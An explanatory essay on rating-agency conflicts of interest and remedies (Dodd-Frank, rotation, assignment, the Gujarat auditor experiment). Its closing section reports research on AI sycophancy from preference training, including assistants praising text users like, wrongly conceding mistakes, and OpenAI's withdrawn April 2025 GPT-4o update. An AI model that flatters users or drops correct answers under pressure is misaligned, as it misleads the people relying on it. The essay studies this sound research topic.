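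Dimitrov and colleagues found that, after allowing for companies' finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. If 40% of bonds had been rated junk before, about 44% would be afterwards. The odds of a false warning, which they define as a junk rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% after, though the evidence for this change is weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

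Lower ratings alone could reflect either defensive caution or real discipline, since an agency that stopped inflating its ratings would also lower them. Dimitrov and colleagues base their case for defensive caution on the false warnings, the weaker market reactions, and differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had found that S&P and Moody's inflated ratings most where Fitch was a strong competitor, so real discipline should have led to the largest corrections in those industries. Instead, the changes were concentrated where Fitch was weak and the two large agencies had the most future profit to protect. Among the 25% of rating announcements from industries with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a junk rating more than doubled, and the average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.49% to 0.40%.

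The evidence from false warnings is weaker than it looks. Few junk bonds default within a year, so nearly every junk rating counts as a false warning, and the increase in false warnings partly repeats the finding that grades fell. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so by this measure stricter ratings had almost no missed defaults to prevent. The increase also depends on adjusting for companies' finances. Without that adjustment, the share of false warnings fell from 45% to 39% and the average grade rose, as expected in a recovery. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they used a two-year window and when they counted only ratings of B-plus or lower as warnings.

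They also tried to rule out the business cycle. The changes in grades and false warnings grew stronger when they moved the starting date from July 2009, when the bill contained little about agencies, to July 2010, when it became law. Ratings also became stricter after the 2001 recession, but they did not find a link to Fitch's market share or a weaker reaction to downgrades in that episode, so those two results are the best evidence that something other than the business cycle was involved in 2010.

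### What later studies found

The weaker reaction to downgrades may result from how the periods were compared. Dimitrov and colleagues include the financial crisis in the period before the Act, and investors react strongly to bad news in a crisis. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, treat the crisis as a separate period. They studied 1,180 downgrades between 2003 and 2014 and classed issuers as simple or complex in three ways: by whether the issuer was a financial firm, by its number of business lines, and by its number of locations. The ranges below cover all three classifications.

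| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | Before the crisis | During the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple issuers | 0.50–0.53% | 0.96–2.11% | 0.73–0.96% |
| Complex issuers | 0.46–0.52% | 1.43–2.33% | 0.10–0.31% |

Downgrades of simple issuers became more informative than they were in the years before the crisis. Averaging the first two columns into a single "before" period could make the same figures look like a decline. The averages for complex issuers fell, but Jankowitsch and colleagues found no significant change after allowing for other differences between the bonds.

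Other studies also point to better ratings. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants*, found that after the Act agencies relied more on measurable financial information and their ratings predicted defaults better. Rieber (2021), in *Regulating a highly concentrated industry*, examined more than 65,000 rating actions and found that ratings became more accurate and agencies updated them more often. These effects were weaker for European firms, which makes it more likely that American law played a part.

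*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) reports that after the Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, mostly in industries where lawsuits are common. They reversed fewer of those upgrades, and fewer of the upgraded companies defaulted. Downgrades hardly changed. One-sided penalties should produce this pattern, since an upgrade is legally riskier than a downgrade, but here the extra caution also seems to have made ratings more accurate.

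The Act may have made ratings less informative. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* reports that agencies applied their standards more mechanically after the Act, so companies with the same grade became more alike and ratings lost some information. An analyst who fears a lawsuit has good reason to prefer a ratio she can document to a judgement she can't, even when the judgement is sound.

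Francesca Toscano compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. According to the Mike Ilitch School of Business, she found that S&P's were lower after the Act, especially for the companies that could bring agencies the most revenue. S&P therefore seems to have catered less to issuers. Her evidence that S&P also became more accurate is less persuasive, because it consists of fewer large rating changes and reversals, which could mean only that the ratings were more stable.

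Together, the later studies make it fairly likely that corporate ratings became stricter and somewhat more accurate, at least for companies that are easy to analyse. How much of this the law caused is much less certain, because the agencies had just been badly embarrassed and might have become more careful without it. The studies also cover only corporate ratings, which had been mildly inflated. We know least about the Act's effect on structured finance, where ratings had failed most badly. Dimitrov and colleagues left it out because that market had changed too much for a fair comparison.

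### Disclosure

Other rules relied on disclosure. SEC Rule 17g-5 requires a bank that arranges a structured deal to make the data it gives its chosen agency available to the other recognised agencies. The SEC hoped that rivals would publish unsolicited ratings and so expose inflated ones. Few did, probably because nobody pays for such ratings and an agency that embarrasses a bank may lose the bank's next deal. The rule does not seem to have changed ratings much.

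Rule 17g-5 also bars an agency from rating a product that it helped to design. Baghai and Becker doubt that the ban has much effect, because forbidden recommendations are hard to distinguish from permitted feedback. For example, if an agency tells a bank that its AAA tranche is $3 million too large, the bank knows what to change.

Agencies must also publish their rating histories and the past performance of their ratings. Researchers can use these figures to check an agency's record, but issuers can also use them to find the most lenient agency. The SEC inspects the agencies every year, and its reports might be more informative if they named the agency behind each finding. Partnoy describes a 2015 report in which inspectors found that one of the larger agencies had repeatedly applied the wrong method to structured deals, and that senior staff had changed a rating committee's decisions against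 the agency's own policy. The report didn't name the agency, and the SEC refused Partnoy's freedom of information request for the names. The inspections have mostly led to paperwork because anonymous findings can't damage an agency's reputation.

Congress also removed the agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, which stops companies from giving inside information to selected outsiders. Without the exemption, agencies might have lost access to companies' private information, and that access is one of the better arguments for issuer-pays. But the agencies expected little to change, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). The regulation still lets a company share information with anyone who agrees to keep it confidential.

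None of these rules requires an agency to tell readers how much a particular client paid. Indian rules do, but Baghai and Becker found that publishing the fees did not stop agencies there from favouring their consulting clients.

Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected the listener to discount their advice. The listeners did discount it, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than listeners who weren't told about the conflict. Students estimating the value of coins are very different from bond investors, but the experiment shows that a warning is not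 enough if the reader can't tell how large the bias is.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Dodd-Frank required every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its regulations with other measures of risk. If a doubtful rating is worth buying because regulations rely on ratings, this change should have reduced the demand for inflated ratings.

Bank regulators went furthest in reducing reliance on ratings. Since January 2013, a national bank has had to decide for itself whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. It may consult ratings, but it must also consider and document other evidence. The SEC also changed its rules for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and promise investors quick withdrawals. These funds once had to keep 97% of their securities in the top rating category. Now a fund's board must find that each security "presents minimal credit risks",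 based on factors such as the issuer's finances and access to cash.

Partnoy lists many places where ratings remained in use. Federal loans for highways and water projects still required investment-grade ratings, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote a new rule with a cutoff at BBB-minus. The Act also did not affect state law, international bank standards or private investors' own guidelines. Bradshaw (2021) found that agencies still held a "quasi-governmental position in the economy".

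Even this partial removal seems to have affected the market. *The Game Changer* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2021) studied companies near the line between junk and investment grade. Before the Act, such a company could gain a lot from a third rating, usually Fitch's, if S&P and Moody's put it on opposite sides of the line. After the Act, fewer of these companies bought a third rating, and those ratings had much less effect on their borrowing costs.

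State regulators, by contrast, mostly kept ratings in the formula for insurers' capital requirements. The main exception is mortgage securities, for which regulators have used loss estimates from outside modelling firms since shortly after the crisis. Mutual funds also kept using ratings in their investment mandates. Jankowitsch and colleagues grouped bonds by how much of each insurers and mutual funds owned, and found that downgrades had become more informative mainly where these investors owned little. The threat of lawsuits was the same for both groups of bonds, so it can't easily explain the difference. Insurers and mutual funds may buy different kinds of bonds than other investors do, but the result fits the theory that agencies have less reason to be accurate when buyers need the grade itself. The later boom in private letter ratings also happened among insurers.

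## Rotation, assignment and investor payment: changing who picks and pays the rater

Lawsuits, disclosure and the removal of ratings from regulations all left issuers choosing and paying the agencies that rate them. Other remedies would change that arrangement. Rotation limits how long an issuer can keep the same agency, assignment lets someone else choose the agency, and investor payment shifts the cost of ratings from issuers to investors.

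### Why long relationships might bias ratings

A company that has dealt with S&P for eleven years tends to get a better grade than a similar company in its first year. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied 1,263 listed American companies that S&P rated for at least three years in a row between 1986 and 2005. He found a difference of 0.61 notches after allowing for the companies' finances and other observable features.

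S&P does not seem to have had a good reason for this, such as favourable private information gathered over the years. The companies with long relationships did not default less often than the others. Investors also demanded higher yields on their bonds than on newer clients' bonds with the same grade, and S&P was more likely to downgrade the long-standing clients later.

Mählmann offers two explanations. A company may learn over the years which information moves its rating and how to appeal a grade it dislikes, or the agency may cater to a client that has brought it a lot of business. He sees no simple way to tell these apart, but one result fits the first explanation better. When the bonds of long-standing clients got into trouble, S&P downgraded them sooner, after a smaller rise in their yields. An agency protecting its best clients would more likely have waited.

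Rotation could help in either case. A company that has learned to manage one agency would have to start again with another, though much of what it knew would still apply because agencies publish their methods. Rotation would also reduce the reward for catering to the company. If a company pays an agency $1 million a year and would stay for ten more years without rotation, an agency that offends it risks losing $10 million. If the law limits the relationship to four years, the agency risks only the remaining $3 million in its first year, and nothing in its last year unless it hopes the company will come back.

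### Europe's rule for re-securitisations

The European Commission proposed in 2011 that most issuers be required to change agencies every few years. But the law the European Union adopted in 2013 covers only re-securitisations, which pool the tranches of earlier deals, as many CDOs did before the crisis. An agency may rate new re-securitisations of assets from the same originator for at most four years. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before rating more. Small agencies are exempt, and the limit does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of an originator's re-securitisations.

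Official reviews came too early to show much about whether the rule worked. Europe's rating-agency supervisor reported in 2015 and the Commission in 2016, but a contract signed in mid-2013 would not reach the four-year limit until 2017. Banks were also issuing hardly any re-securitisations by then. The Commission did not extend the rule to other products, and since 2019 European law has banned most new re-securitisations, so more than a decade of the rule has produced little evidence about rotation.

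A broader rule would need more agencies than most markets have. If an agency must take four years off from an issuer after every four years of rating it, the agency can serve that issuer at most half the time. An issuer that always needs two ratings would therefore need at least four agencies. In the United States, the three largest agencies issued about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Morningstar DBRS and KBRA are credible alternatives in structured finance, but a large company selling ordinary bonds might struggle to find a fourth agency that its investors accept.

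### Rotating analysts and auditors

Rotating individual analysts is cheaper than rotating agencies. European rules let a lead analyst work on the same client for up to four years, then require a break of at least two. Some evidence supports this kind of limit. In a 2016 study, Cesare Fracassi, Stefan Petry and Geoffrey Tate compared different agencies' ratings of the same American companies and found that analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they covered a company. A new analyst brings a fresh view and has no friendships to protect. But the agency still earns the same fee from the same client, so her manager still has a reason to keep that client happy.

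The longest experience with rotation comes from auditing, where companies also choose and pay the firm that checks them. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the Act requires only the partners in charge to rotate. The American audit regulator raised firm rotation again in 2011 and later dropped it. In 2014 the European Union adopted a rule that listed companies must normally change audit firms after ten years, though countries may allow twenty if the company invites competing bids.

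The main objection to rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the company. Italy introduced rotation for listed companies in the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found that audit quality there was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, even though the new auditors worked extra hours. South Korea required companies to change audit firms every six years from 2006 to 2010, and researchers there found higher costs and no clear improvement in quality. A new rating agency would probably have a similar disadvantage, since rating agencies also rely on private information and knowledge of a company's history.

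Rotation also leaves the client free to choose the next firm. If companies prefer lenient auditors, a firm that is strict with one client may win fewer others. Under South Korea's later reform, a listed company may choose its auditor for six years, and then the regulator usually designates one for the next three. An earlier Korean study by Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found less aggressive accounting at companies with designated auditors than at companies that had chosen their own. But the regulator had not picked those companies at random, so designation may not explain all of the difference.

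### How an assigning board would work

The main American proposal for assigning rating agencies came from Senator Al Franken. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to add his amendment to the bill that became Dodd-Frank. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the amendment's text.

The amendment applied only to structured finance. An issuer seeking a first rating would have to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board instead of asking an agency directly. Investor representatives would hold most of the board's seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, agencies and an independent member. The board would pick an agency from a list of qualified ones, by lottery, rotation or some other method, and could not consider the issuer's preference. An agency could refuse a job but would have to give its reasons in writing.

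The issuer would still pay. Agencies could set their own fees unless the board decided to regulate fees. The board would evaluate every agency at least once a year and could give more work to those that did well. In theory, an agency would no longer risk losing a client by giving a strict rating, because it would keep its place in the lottery, and it might get more deals if its ratings proved accurate.

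Accuracy takes a long time to measure. Suppose a careful agency gives 500 securities its top grade, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defaulting within five years. The expected number of defaults is 0.5, compared with 1 for a laxer agency whose securities are twice as risky. If defaults are independent, the careful agency has a 61% chance of seeing none, and the lax one has a 37% chance. A board that evaluated them every year would mostly be rewarding luck. It could learn more from lower grades, where defaults are more common, or from later downgrades, but downgrades depend on the agency's willingness to admit a mistake.

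The amendment also let issuers buy more ratings once they had the assigned one. This could defeat the amendment's purpose under the insurance rule described earlier, which uses the second-lowest of three or more ratings. If the assigned agency rated a tranche BB-plus, the issuer could buy ratings of BBB-minus from two agencies it chose itself, and the tranche would then count as investment grade.

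### Why the SEC did not adopt it

When the House and Senate combined their bills, they replaced the amendment with section 939F of Dodd-Frank. This directed the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system, using Franken's version unless it found a better one. But the SEC had to set up the system only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could decide to do nothing.

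SEC staff finished the study in December 2012. They worried that issuers would still use the additional ratings to shop for favorable ones, that some agencies might not take part, and that the same few firms might keep dominating the market. According to Orrick, the report compared an assignment system with changes to Rule 17g-5, the data-sharing rule, and with other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable on these options. The SEC held one in May 2013, described on its page *Credit Ratings Roundtable*, but never set up the board.

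The industry still opposed assignment. The Structured Finance Association (2021) argued that it would replace one conflict of interest with another and give the government too much control. The first point has some merit, because an agency that depends on a board for work will want to please the board. Even with an investor majority, the board might not prefer accurate ratings, since investors such as insurers can also gain from high ones. But a board that sees hundreds of deals has less to gain from a high rating on any one of them than the bank selling that deal does.

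Several of these objections concern details that Congress or the SEC could have changed. For example, a rule could have made the assigned rating the one that counts for regulation, which would have stopped issuers from outvoting it with other ratings. Other objections depend on how agencies would behave, which a trial on a random share of deals could have helped to show. Researchers ran such a trial in another market where the inspected party hires the inspector.

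### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

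Under the old system, auditors already needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

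The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
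- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The results for particulates, an air pollutant, were striking. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed a suspicious number of readings just below the limit:

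| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows that some false reporting continued.

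Some firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee. Because these were the same firms, with the same skill and character, the difference is hard to explain by better auditors moving into the new system.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

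The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because more honest reports exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off power or water, compared with fewer than 10% when a reading was below one and a half times the limit.

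A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They give reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those plants' long records of violations. Still, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

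### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In particular, it can't show that assigning auditors or changing who paid them would have worked without the back-checks.

Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which gives some clues about its effect. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants in the new system, with no similar rise at the others. The bonus is the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have mattered on their own, but the evidence for this is weaker. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their other plants.

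Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors get more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent readings as before. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if a regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors will still skip the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, though the experiment did not test it.

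Two things made the reform easier in Gujarat than it would be for credit ratings. A back-check could show within a couple of weeks whether an auditor had reported the truth, whereas a rating is a forecast that may take years to test. The auditors also already knew how to measure pollution, while an assigned rating agency would need a good model of how thousands of loans might default together, which it might lack even if it had no reason to lie.

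The regulator approved similar changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment but leave the fee, and how auditors receive it, to later guidelines. They also still mention audits that the project's owner assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. If plants can still negotiate the fee, or choose the auditor for some audits, India will have copied only part of the system the researchers tested.

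### Paying before the answer is known

A smaller change would keep the issuer as payer but stop the fee from depending on the result. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three large agencies under which banks had to pay for the initial review of a mortgage deal, whether or not they used the agency's rating. An agency that proposed a low grade would still earn something for its work.

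Upfront payment weakens an agency's motive to inflate a given rating, but the bank can still take its next deal elsewhere, and it can collect several opinions and publish only the most favorable. Bolton and colleagues therefore suggest combining upfront fees with compulsory publication of every rating. Cuomo's agreement did not usefully test the idea, because the market for new subprime mortgage securities had nearly vanished by the time the agreement took effect.

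### Making investors pay

Subscription is the oldest form of investor payment, and its main problem is still the free rider, who benefits without paying. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $1,000 to each of 500 investors. Together they would gain $500,000, so the rating is worth producing. But if the grade leaks once 20 investors have subscribed, those 20 would have to pay $5,000 each for something worth $1,000 to them. The agency can guard its ratings more closely, but then small investors can't see them and outsiders can't easily check the agency's record.

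Existing subscription agencies show some benefits of investor payment. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The gap was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as would be expected if it were catering to issuers. In China, an association of financial institutions set up China Bond Rating in 2010 as an investor-paid alternative to agencies that gave most issuers very high grades. Its own grades have generally been much lower, which makes it a useful second opinion, though a lower grade is not always more accurate. Investor payment may also bias ratings, since Egan-Jones seems to have favoured bonds that its subscribers held.

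Several proposals try to make free riders pay. The SEC described four of them in 2011, drawing on work by Congress's audit office:

- Under a transaction levy, issuers and investors would each pay a small fee when a security is first sold and whenever it changes hands. The agency would earn money over the security's whole life, which gives it more reason to keep the rating up to date.
- Under a user-pays rule, anyone with a rated security in their accounts would have to pay for the rating, and auditors would check that they had.
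- In a designation system, the issuer would put the fee into a fund and give its data to every interested agency. Investors who bought the security would then decide which agencies deserved the money.
- Large investors could also own an agency themselves. Issuers would need a rating from it as well as one from an agency of their choice.

A levy solves the free-rider problem best, because nobody can buy the security without contributing. But somebody must still choose the agency, and if the issuer does, much of the old conflict remains. The designation system gives that choice to investors, who can reward good research after reading it. They already own the security by then, though, so they may prefer whichever agency graded it highest. No country has tried any of the four on a large scale, so the case for each rests mostly on theory.

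### Publicly owned agencies

A government could also pay for ratings out of taxes and publish them free, which would remove both the issuer's fee and the free-rider problem. The European Commission considered a public agency in 2011 but estimated its cost at €300 million to €500 million over five years and worried about its independence. A public agency would have a conflict of interest when it rated the debt of the government that funded it. Private attempts to found a European non-profit agency failed to raise enough money.

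Public bodies already produce some ratings. The French central bank grades about 300,000 companies, partly to decide which loans it will accept as security when it lends to banks. It has a good reason to be accurate, because it could lose money if a grade were too high. A public agency that graded bonds for other people to buy would not have that reason.

American insurance regulators came close to a public system for mortgage securities when they began choosing outside firms to estimate losses. The new rules based capital requirements on expected losses alone, leaving almost no cushion for unexpected ones. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers became much more willing to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade. A neutral estimate offers little protection if the rule that uses it is lenient, and those who wanted generous ratings can lobby for lenient rules instead.

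### Would agencies be accurate if issuers stopped paying?

All these proposals assume that agencies could rate well with better incentives. Lucas (2023) disputes this in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. He looks at a period when agencies had almost no new subprime business to win. Sales of subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to almost nothing. If the hope of new fees had been keeping ratings too high, S&P should have corrected them quickly.

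In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose all their principal, and all of them eventually did. S&P had rated 39 of them investment grade at the time of the prediction. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge credit. In his view, the company had gone decades without needing that skill because issuers wanted high ratings and regulations guaranteed demand for them.

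Lucas is comparing S&P with research he helped write at UBS, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the losses bear out UBS's predictions. His claim that only a lack of skill can explain S&P's slowness is too strong, because any of three other reasons could have delayed a competent analyst. The banks that had sold these securities were still S&P's clients for other kinds of debt. Rapid downgrades might also have looked like an admission of guilt to investors who were preparing lawsuits, and agencies generally try not to change ratings often.

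The weaker version of Lucas's argument is more persuasive. An agency that no longer gains from inflating its ratings doesn't automatically gain from making them accurate, and it may need years to learn how. In Gujarat, auditors who already knew how to measure pollution reported it more honestly when their incentives changed. If Lucas is even partly right about S&P, the same change would have achieved less there. He would require agencies to earn a balanced share of their income from research that investors buy, which would give them a reason to develop skilled analysts. But it would also make them depend more on investors, who may want particular bonds to do well.

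### What each measure removes and leaves

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating agencies | Fees expected from one client far into the future | The issuer's choice of the next agency; loss of knowledge at each change | Hardly at all for ratings; mixed results for auditors |
| Rotating analysts | Personal ties and habits | The agency's interest in the fee | Indirectly, through studies of how long analysts cover a company |
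| Upfront fees | Dependence of one fee on one result | Shopping, and the threat to take later deals elsewhere | Not usefully; the market collapsed |
| Assignment by a board | The issuer's choice of the first agency | Additional ratings that the issuer buys; pressure on the board | Never tried for ratings |
| Assignment with pooled pay, back-checks and pay for accuracy | Most of an auditor's gain from pleasing the client | Possible collusion with the checkers; doubt about which part matters | A large randomised experiment, on pollution audits |
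| Investor subscriptions | The issuer's fee | Free riders; subscribers who want high grades | Real agencies in the United States and China, with mixed results |
| Levy or designation by investors | Free riders | The question of who chooses, or owners who prefer high grades | Theory only |
| Public agency | The issuer's fee and free riders | Political pressure; weak reasons to be accurate | Central banks' own ratings, which serve a narrower purpose |

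## How AI assistants come to affirm their users

A rating analyst decides each grade herself and usually knows which client is paying, whereas nobody at an AI company decides how ChatGPT will answer one woman's question about her bakery. The company shapes all the answers in advance through training, part of which rewards answers that people like. If those people slightly prefer agreement, the assistant may agree far more often than they would have wanted.

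### From comparisons to a trained model

An assistant starts out as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then begin preference training by having people called raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

The developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The difference between two scores reflects how often raters would pick one answer over the other. In the most common version, called the Bradley–Terry model,

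score advantage = ln(share of wins / share of losses).

Finally, the developers adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher scores. They also penalise it for moving far from the original model, since a model that pursues the score alone can drift into strange behaviour that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse where this process ends up if the training works perfectly. When there are only two possible answers, their formula becomes

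new odds = old odds × e^(score advantage / penalty weight).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct her. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so that answer's score advantage is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The original model was equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Dividing 0.20 by 0.1 gives 2, and e² is about 7.4. The trained model therefore agrees with odds of 7.4 to 1, or about 88% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split.

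The result depends heavily on the penalty weight:

| Penalty weight | Trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. As the weight drops below 1, it increasingly gives the answer that raters chose more often, even if the margin was small.

The result also depends on how often the original model agrees with the false belief. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same training at a weight of 0.1 raises this to about 7%. If raters instead prefer the correction 55% of the time, training helps the user by reducing agreement, for example from 50% to 12%.

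### Do raters prefer agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it, and they sometimes abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them. In the most extreme case, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

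To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though they also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

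Preference training was probably not the only cause of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Some was also present before that stage began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

People can also prefer an agreeable answer because the user is right. To separate the two cases, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They did the work at Meta, which has its own assistant. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 points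 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, so the 55% in the example is realistic. But much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The results for users who were wrong varied by dataset. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that rewarding deserved agreement can teach a model to agree in general.

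Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used the models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch increased sycophancy, and on the rest doing so reduced it.

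They also suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because she may hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, though the datasets differ in other ways and weren't designed to test it. If the idea is right, a company should be especially careful with ratings from its own users.

Companies also use AI models instead of human raters to grade answers, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried it on a small model. When the grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some raised the rate of inappropriate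 agreement and others lowered it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings caused trouble for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Changes to memory and the use of newer data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

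The standard evaluations before launch generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

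*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of ChatGPT on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

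OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted.

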